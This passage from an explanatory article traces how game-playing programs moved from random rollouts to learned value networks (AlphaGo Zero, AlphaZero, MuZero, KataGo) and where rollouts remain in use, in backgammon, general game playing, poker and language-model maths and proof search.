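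Boige and colleagues point out that the policy target is available as soon as the search finishes, but the value target is not available until the game ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the loss that replaces the game's result, $z$, with the search's own value estimate. This would remove the delay, but the target would then contain the network's errors. DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both use the final result.

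### Playing games out during training

Each of these training games works like a very slow, strong rollout. A game of 150 moves takes 240,000 simulations, or about a minute at 0.4 seconds per move, while one of AlphaGo's fast rollouts took about a millisecond. The smaller AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million such games and the larger one from 29 million. The program now played games to the end during training instead of during its search in a match, and in training it had time to find much better moves.

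Search makes the play in these games much stronger. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated 3,055, close to AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 graphics chips. With 5 seconds of search per move, it was rated 5,185. The training searches were shorter, so the gap there was probably smaller, but the game results still came from much stronger play than the network could produce without search. In the notation used earlier, the value network learned $v^p$ for a much stronger policy $p$. This should usually bring it closer to $v^*$, although strong players can still fail to punish each other's mistakes.

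Dropping rollouts also has a drawback. A rollout starts from the position being evaluated, so it provides new evidence about that position even if the network has never seen anything similar. Training games help only if the network generalises correctly from them, and it can fail to do so, as in KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups.

Before AlphaGo Zero, other methods had used played-out games to train a policy. Silver and colleagues describe one that ran many rollouts after each legal move, trained a policy to prefer the move with the best average result, and used the improved policy in the next rollouts. AlphaGo Zero followed the same cycle but used tree search to choose the better moves. A related method, which also trained a value function on truncated rollouts, had produced record results in Tetris.

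AlphaGo Zero didn't play many of its training games to the end, because it resigned when a game looked clearly lost. In those games, the network's own evaluations helped determine the result it was then trained on. DeepMind turned off resignation in 10% of games to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and set the resignation threshold to keep that share below 5%.

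An evaluator that ends games early can reinforce its own mistakes, whereas a full rollout is always scored by the rules of Go. Tian and colleagues found that early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the training games became less varied. They corrected this by sampling equal numbers of Black and White wins.

### DeepMind's reasons

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that the program relied on its high-quality networks instead of rollouts. They said that this change, the single network, and the simpler input all improved performance and made the program more general. They gave most of the credit to the new training algorithm and did not estimate the effect of dropping rollouts.

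AlphaGo Zero was mainly meant to reach superhuman strength without human knowledge of Go, and rollouts conflicted with that aim because they relied on such knowledge. AlphaGo's rollout policy depended on handcrafted features. Even random rollouts normally follow a rule against filling one's own eyes, because otherwise both players would kill their own safe groups. According to Silver and colleagues, all previous programs had used this rule, but AlphaGo Zero did not.

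Dropping rollouts also simplified the search, because AlphaGo Zero no longer needed separate totals for rollouts and network values. Simulations that reached the end of the game still used the exact result.

Saving computation was probably not the main reason for dropping rollouts. Master, the version that played Ke Jie, still used rollouts but needed only a tenth of the computing power of AlphaGo Lee. In a Reddit question session in October 2017, Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers, attributed this reduction mainly to the better training and architecture of the combined network.

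David Silver told the same readers that before the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo had "delusions", misjudging the board for many moves in a row. The team was tempted to add more Go knowledge, but had the most success with less knowledge and more reinforcement learning. This may explain why the team was willing to give up a handcrafted rollout policy, though Silver didn't mention rollouts in that answer.

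DeepMind may also have dropped rollouts because the network became so accurate that mixing them in made its evaluations worse. If rollouts and the network both have an error of 0.4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for mixing two estimates gives them equal weights. If training cuts the network's error to 0.1 and the correlation stays the same, giving rollouts any weight makes the combined estimate less accurate. DeepMind didn't publish the real figures for Master.

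The match between Zero and Master doesn't settle the question either. Master also started from human games and used handcrafted inputs, and either difference could have held it back. Rollouts might even have made Master stronger. A direct test would be to play matches using AlphaGo Zero's finished network with different weights on the rollouts, but the AlphaGo Zero paper reports no such test.

### Similar programs that used rollouts

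A program can learn from its own searches and still use rollouts. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed almost the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero's, which they called Expert Iteration and tested on 9×9 Hex. Their search evaluated leaves with both random rollouts and a value network, and adding the value network made the program significantly stronger.

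The paper gives the network's value a weight of 0.75. Its main text describes a weighted average, which would leave 0.25 for the rollouts. But the formula in its appendix adds the weighted network value to the full rollout average, which gives the rollouts slightly more influence than the network.

The finished program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. Anthony and colleagues didn't test the program without rollouts, so these results don't show whether rollouts helped.

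Rollouts might have helped more in this program than they would have in AlphaGo Zero, because Hex games are quick to simulate and the value network had weaker training data. Anthony and colleagues didn't have the computing power to generate enough games with a full search on every move, so they used games played by the policy network alone, as DeepMind had done for AlphaGo Fan. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times more computation in training. Playing games out during training instead of during search works best for a developer with enough computing power to generate millions of strong games.

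Wang, Preuss and Plaat came closer to testing the effect of adding rollouts back. One version of their AlphaZero-style program used a random rollout instead of the network's value at every leaf for the first five of 100 training rounds. They trained each version eight times on 6×6 boards and then held a tournament.

In Gobang, the versions that started with rollouts had an average rating of about 50, while the ordinary program's was about −100. Rollouts also helped in Connect Four, where mixing them with the network's values worked even better. In Othello, rollouts alone made little difference, perhaps because its games are longer and each search had only 100 simulations.

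The advantage in Gobang and Connect Four remained after 95 more rounds without rollouts. This supports the idea that rollouts are useful while the network is close to random. The result doesn't show whether they would help a fully trained network choose moves, and both games are much smaller than Go.

### AlphaZero: one program for three games

In December 2017, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same approach to chess and shogi as well as Go with AlphaZero, which they trained separately for each game. AlphaZero used almost the same loop and loss as AlphaGo Zero, but it predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, so it could handle draws. It also updated one network continuously, without the 400-game matches that decided whether a new AlphaGo Zero network was good enough.

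AlphaZero used the same search settings for Go, chess and shogi, apart from the amount of noise at the root. A rollout policy like AlphaGo's would have needed new features for chess and shogi, so a learned evaluator made it much easier to use one program for all three games.

Besides beating Stockfish at chess, AlphaZero won 90 games against the shogi champion Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go, it won 60 games to 40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The chess and shogi results don't compare a network with rollouts, though, because Stockfish and Elmo used handcrafted evaluation with alpha-beta search.

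*Multiplayer AlphaZero* (2019), which extends the method to more than two players, describes the network's value as a substitute for a rollout result. This description is useful as long as "rollout" means a game between players who search before every move, because AlphaZero's network learned to predict the results of those games rather than the quick, weak games that older programs played from each leaf.

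### MuZero: search without the rules

AlphaZero's search still needed the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, learned its own substitute for the rules. It had three trained functions:

- A representation function turned the current board, or recent screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
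- A dynamics function took a hidden state and a possible move and produced the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- A prediction function gave move probabilities and a value for each hidden state.

During a search, MuZero applied the dynamics function once for each new leaf and then used the predicted value. It never reconstructed the board. The hidden state only had to contain enough information to predict rewards, values and good moves.

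A full rollout would be risky in such a model. MuZero trained on sequences of five imagined moves, whereas a game of Go can last well over a hundred. If each imagined move had a 1% chance of introducing a serious error, 95% of five-move sequences would be free of them, but only 22% of 150-move sequences would. The final result would also be a prediction, because the search has no rules for scoring a finished board.

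Schrittwieser and colleagues mention that errors can compound in earlier systems that plan with learned models, but they don't give this as a reason for leaving out rollouts. MuZero builds on AlphaZero, which had already dropped rollouts.

The learned model was accurate enough for long searches in Go. MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move, although its network did less computation per position. It also matched AlphaZero at up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times the thinking time used in training. But in Atari video games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate.

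MuZero also changed how far its training games had to run. In board games, the value still learned from the final result. For Atari, where games can be very long, the target was

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Here the $u$ terms are the rewards from the next $n$ steps of actual play, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\nu_{t+n}$ is the search's estimate of the value after those steps. This resembles a truncated rollout, except that the moves came from the full search and the program used the result for training instead of for choosing its next move.

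### Open programs and current engines

Independent developers soon reproduced the approach. Tian and colleagues trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics chips, and it reached superhuman strength in nine days. An early version, running on a single graphics chip with 50 seconds per move, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, who had no time limit. It also beat Leela Zero, a program that volunteers had trained by pooling their computers, by 980 games to 18.

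KataGo reached this level with much less computation. It beat both ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days of training, according to Wang and colleagues. ELF OpenGo's main training run took about 16 days and used roughly 32,000 GPU-days on the same type of chip, more than 60 times as much.

KataGo was efficient partly because it learned more from each finished game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (David Wu, 2019) describes training the network to predict the final score and the owner of every point, as well as the winner, much as CGI's network had done. If Black misplays one corner and loses by half a point, the result alone records only a loss, while the ownership targets show the network which areas Black held and which it lost. Older programs could get similar information by averaging the final boards of many rollouts, but KataGo's network predicts it directly.

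Later work on KataGo has continued to focus on better networks. In May 2024, its developers released a larger network that took longer to evaluate each position but, in early tests, was stronger for the same total thinking time. KataGo has since added transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that its analysis with them is significantly stronger at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It says it kept the number of "playouts" the same, but in KataGo a playout is a simulation that ends in a network evaluation rather than a rollout.

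*Minibal* (2026), which adapts game search to produce evenly matched games, calls AlphaZero's approach a dominant template for superhuman play in games where both sides see everything. Chess is a partial exception because the leading engine, Stockfish, uses alpha-beta search instead of MCTS, though it doesn't use rollouts either. Stockfish 19 was trained on a Leela network's scores, so it benefits indirectly from the same kind of self-play training that replaced rollouts in Go.

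## Where are rollouts still used?

AlphaGo Zero did not need rollouts because DeepMind had the time and computing power to train a very accurate network for one game. Rollouts are still useful when nobody has trained such a network, or when a single position matters enough to spend minutes or hours on it.

### Backgammon analysis

Backgammon players still use rollouts to find the best of several moves. As in Tesauro and Galperin's experiments, a program plays the game out many times after each candidate move, using a strong neural network to choose both sides' moves, and compares the average results. Most players accept these results even when they seem counterintuitive, and modern opening theory is based mainly on rollouts. Backgammon is well suited to the method because a strong policy already exists, games are quick to simulate, and the analyst can let the program run as long as needed.

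A common rollout has 1,296 games. Two dice can land in 36 ways, so the first two rolls have 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations, and the program plays one game with each. This removes the luck of those two rolls. If $z$ is the result and $d$ stands for the first two rolls, the variance of a single game has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(z) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid d]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(z \mid d)\big]$$

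With random dice, both parts add noise to the average. With balanced dice, each $d$ occurs exactly once, so only the second part remains.

If the position is level and every win counts one point, a single result has a variance of 1. With random dice, the average of 1,296 games has a standard error of 1/36, or about 0.028. If the first two rolls account for 20% of the variance, balanced dice reduce the error to 0.025, which would take 1,620 games with random dice. That error is still too large to distinguish moves that differ by 0.01 points, as backgammon moves often do.

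Balanced dice don't correct the policy's mistakes. In a back game, a player who is far behind keeps some pieces deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a late chance to hit. Suppose a move leads to a back game that an expert would win 35% of the time, but the program plays back games badly and wins only 30%. The rollout then gives the move a value of −0.40 instead of −0.30. If the alternative is worth −0.35, the rollout ranks the wrong move higher, and playing more games doesn't fix the error. Rollouts by different programs can therefore give slightly different answers.

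### Games a program has never seen

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without human help. The most successful programs once used minimax search with an evaluation function that they built automatically for each new game. In *Learning Simulation Control in General Game-Playing Agents*, Finnsson and Björnsson (2010) explain that many developers switched to MCTS with rollouts because a rollout needs only the rules, while a hastily built evaluation function may miss something essential about the game and even make the program pursue the wrong goal.

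Purely random rollouts are weak, so their program, CadiaPlayer, learned during the search which moves to prefer. Its basic method recorded the average result $Q(a)$ of all simulated games in which a player made move $a$, at whatever point in the game. Later rollouts chose moves with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

Results ranged from 0 to 100 and $\tau$ was 10, so a move with an average of 60 was 2.7 times as likely as one with an average of 50.

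With 10 seconds per move, this method won 90% of games against random rollouts in Breakthrough and 61% in Othello, but only 41% in Skirmish, a chess-like game about capturing pieces. The value of a Skirmish move depends heavily on which piece it captures, and an average over all positions hides this. A second method used temporal-difference learning on the simulated games to estimate what each type of piece was worth, then made rollouts favour capturing valuable pieces with less valuable ones. It won 96% of its Skirmish games. CadiaPlayer learned a crude evaluation function within seconds, but used it only to choose moves in the rollouts. The game's rules still determined the rollouts' results.

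Two recent papers measured how much a program gains when there is time to train a proper evaluator. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2027), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, compared search methods on eight games with dice or other chance events. They trained 30 networks per game for 10 days each. Every program then had 10 seconds per move and played 1,800 matches per game against expectiminimax, a version of minimax that averages over chance events and also used the networks. Scores run from −100 (losing every match) to +100 (winning every match):

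| Game | MCTS with random rollouts | MCTS with a network |
|---|---|---|
| Azul | −97 | +20 |
| Backgammon | −94 | −10 |
| Can't Stop | −7 | +1 |
| EinStein würfelt nicht! | −10 | +2 |
| Kingdomino | −23 | −6 |
| Mighty Duel Kingdomino | −78 | −1 |
| Martian Dice | −40 | −2 |
| Shogun | −97 | −62 |
| Average | −55.7 | −7.2 |

The network was better in every game, though the difference was small in EinStein würfelt nicht! and Can't Stop. With only 1 second per move, the averages fell to −70.2 for rollouts and −11.1 for the network, so the shorter time hurt rollouts more.

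Backgammon analysts treat rollouts as the best available judgement. Their rollouts use a strong network to choose moves and can run for hours. The rollout program lost about 97% of its backgammon matches, but its rollouts used random moves and had 10 seconds.

In the other paper, Cohen-Solal ran a similar comparison on eight games for three or four players. A player as strong as its opponents wins only a third or a quarter of these games, so with one winner and no draws, it would average −33 with three players and −50 with four. MCTS averaged −71.3 with random rollouts and −49.8 with a network, while the benchmark program averaged −32.7 against copies of itself.

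Rollouts did better in two of the eight games. In Quadamazons, a four-player version of Amazons, they scored −11 and the network −56. In three-player Hex, they scored +1 and the network −7, though the narrow margins of error suggest that most of those games were drawn. Cohen-Solal infers that the networks for these two games were poor. That is plausible, but the evidence is the result it is meant to explain. With 1 second per move, rollouts lost their lead in Quadamazons, probably because there was too little time to average out the noise.

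Cohen-Solal recommends MCTS with rollouts when a developer can't spend several days training on a GPU, or when training fails to produce a good evaluator. Both papers compared trained networks with random rollouts, so they show the benefit of 10 days of training, but not how well rollouts would do with a trained policy or whether adding rollouts to the network would help.

### Poker and hidden cards

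A single number isn't enough to evaluate a position in poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Player 1 secretly chooses first, then Player 2 chooses. Player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that Player 2 will play rock, paper and scissors equally often, which is the optimal strategy. All three leaf positions are then worth 0, so playing rock every time looks as good as any other strategy. But if Player 1 always plays rock, Player 2 can switch to always playing paper, which makes rock worth −1.

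More accurate evaluation wouldn't fix this, because 0 is the correct value against optimal play. Ordinary rollouts would fail too, because if Player 2 follows a fixed optimal policy in every rollout, all three averages approach 0. The true value of each leaf depends on how often Player 1 chooses each move, since Player 2 can adapt to those frequencies. In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so its value doesn't depend on what a player might have done instead.

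Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Before any match, it played against itself to compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. During a hand, it searches for a better strategy, and at each leaf position it lets every remaining player choose one of four strategies for the rest of the hand. These are the blueprint and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often.

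To make the version that folds more, Pluribus multiplies every folding probability by 5 and rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. If the blueprint folds 25% of the time, calls 50% and raises 25%, the new version folds 62.5%, calls 25% and raises 12.5%.

The search treats the choice between the four strategies as one more move. Players can mix the strategies, but because they don't know their opponents' cards, they must make the same choice at all leaf positions they can't tell apart. With two players left, a leaf has 4 × 4 = 16 values instead of one. If a player's strategy is too predictable, an opponent can pick the continuation that exploits it, so the search learns to avoid such strategies.

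Brown and Sandholm don't specify how Pluribus calculates each of these values. To save memory, Pluribus stored only one randomly sampled action per situation for each strategy, which suggests that it played sample hands to the end, as in a rollout.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced the method for two players and proved that, with enough continuation strategies, the search finds part of an optimal strategy for the full game. In that version, only the opponent could choose between continuations, which made the searching player too cautious. In Pluribus, every player can choose, but the guarantee doesn't extend to six players.

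Two earlier poker programs avoided the problem but needed more computation. Libratus searched only when it could reach the end of the hand. DeepStack used leaf values that depended on what each player could believe about the other's cards, which required solving a huge number of smaller games in advance. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early reduced the computation and memory needed for six-player poker by a factor of at least 100,000. Pluribus still searches to the end of the hand in the last two betting rounds, so it needs leaf values only in the earlier rounds.

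Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144, and played on two ordinary processors without graphics chips. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. (The big blind is a compulsory bet, $100 in these games.)

Without a correction for luck, that standard error would have been about three times as large. For each of Pluribus's decisions, Brown and Sandholm adjusted the result $z$ of the hand:

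$$z' = z - \tilde v(a^*) + \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\tilde v(a)$$

Here $a^*$ is the action Pluribus drew, $\sigma(a)$ is the probability it gave to action $a$, and $\tilde v$ is an estimate of each action's value. If Pluribus was lucky and drew an action with an above-average estimate, the formula subtracts the excess. They made a similar adjustment for the cards. The adjustment averages zero even when the estimates are wrong, so it adds no bias. In practice, it cuts the variance by a factor of about nine. An inaccurate evaluator can thus make played-out games more informative without distorting their average, which AlphaGo's weighted mixture can't guarantee.

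Later work usually relies on value functions. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes them as the typical way to stop a search early in games with hidden information. In these games, the value of a position depends on the strategies the players used to reach it, as well as on the cards and bets.

### Planning without an opponent

MCTS has also spread to problems such as designing molecules and rescheduling trains. *Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023) reviewed 129 articles that combined MCTS with neural networks outside games. Of these, 54 used a learned value function to evaluate leaf positions, and 26 used a learned policy to play rollouts. The others used no network for this step or didn't describe it clearly. These counts show that rollouts remained common after AlphaGo Zero, but they don't measure which method worked better.

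In problems without an opponent, a rollout can be useful in itself because it produces a complete solution. A program that designs a molecule can keep the best design from any rollout, while a value network returns only a number. Deng and colleagues, one group in the review, found that the search's final answer was usually worse than the best solution from its rollouts. The search averages results, so a single excellent solution among many poor ones has little effect on its choice.

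Deng and colleagues also chose the evaluation method by depth. They used a network near the root of the tree and random rollouts further down, where only a few steps remained and playing them out took less computation than running the network. During training, Song and colleagues switched from rollouts with a learned policy to a value network.

### Language models

When a language model solves a maths problem step by step, each partial solution is like a position in a game. In a rollout, the model writes the rest of the solution, and a program then checks the final answer.

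*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses such rollouts in training rather than in search. It modifies PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that makes a model more likely to repeat steps that improve its chance of success. PPO normally estimates that chance with a value network, but in the paper's tests, value networks were barely better than random guessing at ranking alternative next steps.

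VinePPO replaces the value network with rollouts. From each partial solution $s$, the current model writes $K$ completions, and the estimate is their average score:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is 1 if the $k$-th answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 3 of 10 completions succeed before a step and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the step gets a credit of +0.5.

Rollouts suit this task unusually well. PPO needs the current model's chance of success, which is the policy value $v^p$ rather than the optimal value, so rollouts from that model give noisy but unbiased estimates. The program can also return to an earlier point easily, by giving the model the partial text again.

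Kazemnejad and colleagues tested models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school and competition maths. VinePPO consistently beat ordinary PPO on problems not used in training. Each round of training generally took longer because of the extra completions, but VinePPO needed fewer rounds and matched the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time. It also beat GRPO and RLOO, two simpler methods that drop the value network and compare several complete answers to the same problem. Those answers work like rollouts from the start of the problem, so they don't show which step made an answer right or wrong.

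Rollouts are less practical during search because of the compute they need. *TREETHINK* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software library for searching for mathematical proofs, which includes a version of MCTS without rollouts for this reason. Its main experiments allowed 512 expansions per problem, each adding three new steps, for up to 1,536 partial proofs. If each partial proof needed one rollout of up to 4,096 tokens, the limit in the paper's sample settings, a single problem could take 6.3 million tokens. At 5,000 tokens per second, about the fastest speed Kazemnejad and colleagues give for a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, that would take 21 minutes, compared with TreeThink's time limit of eight minutes.

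For formal proofs, TreeThink instead scored a partial proof of $L$ steps by how probable the language model had considered each step:

$$V = \frac{1}{L^\alpha}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the model's probability for step $a_t$ after partial proof $s_t$, and $\alpha$ controls how much the score favours longer proofs. This costs almost nothing because the model already computes these probabilities when it writes the steps. But the score isn't trained to predict success, so a likely step can still lead to a dead end. For maths problems in ordinary language, a second language model judged the partial solutions. The percentages of problems solved were:

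| Problems | One attempt | Best-first search | MCTS without rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | 49.4% | 54.9% | 57.4% |
| Proofs in Isabelle | 42.2% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Proofs in Rocq | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Competition maths in ordinary language | 23.0% | – | 40.0% |

(Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are programs that check formal proofs. Best-first search always extends the partial proof with the highest score.)

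Search used far more computation than a single attempt, so some improvement was likely. It completed about 12 solutions for each ordinary-language problem, so a fairer comparison for those problems is a majority vote among 12 attempts. The vote solved 34.8% of them, though the search also had help from the second model.

Akbudak and colleagues checked that their version of MCTS with rollouts ran, but didn't measure its success rate, so their results don't show whether dropping rollouts lowered it. The paper also reports an eightfold speed-up, but that came from running up to 16 operations at once. On 32 Isabelle problems, running them in parallel cut the average time from 3.72 to 0.46 minutes, while the average number solved fell from 18.5 to 16.25.
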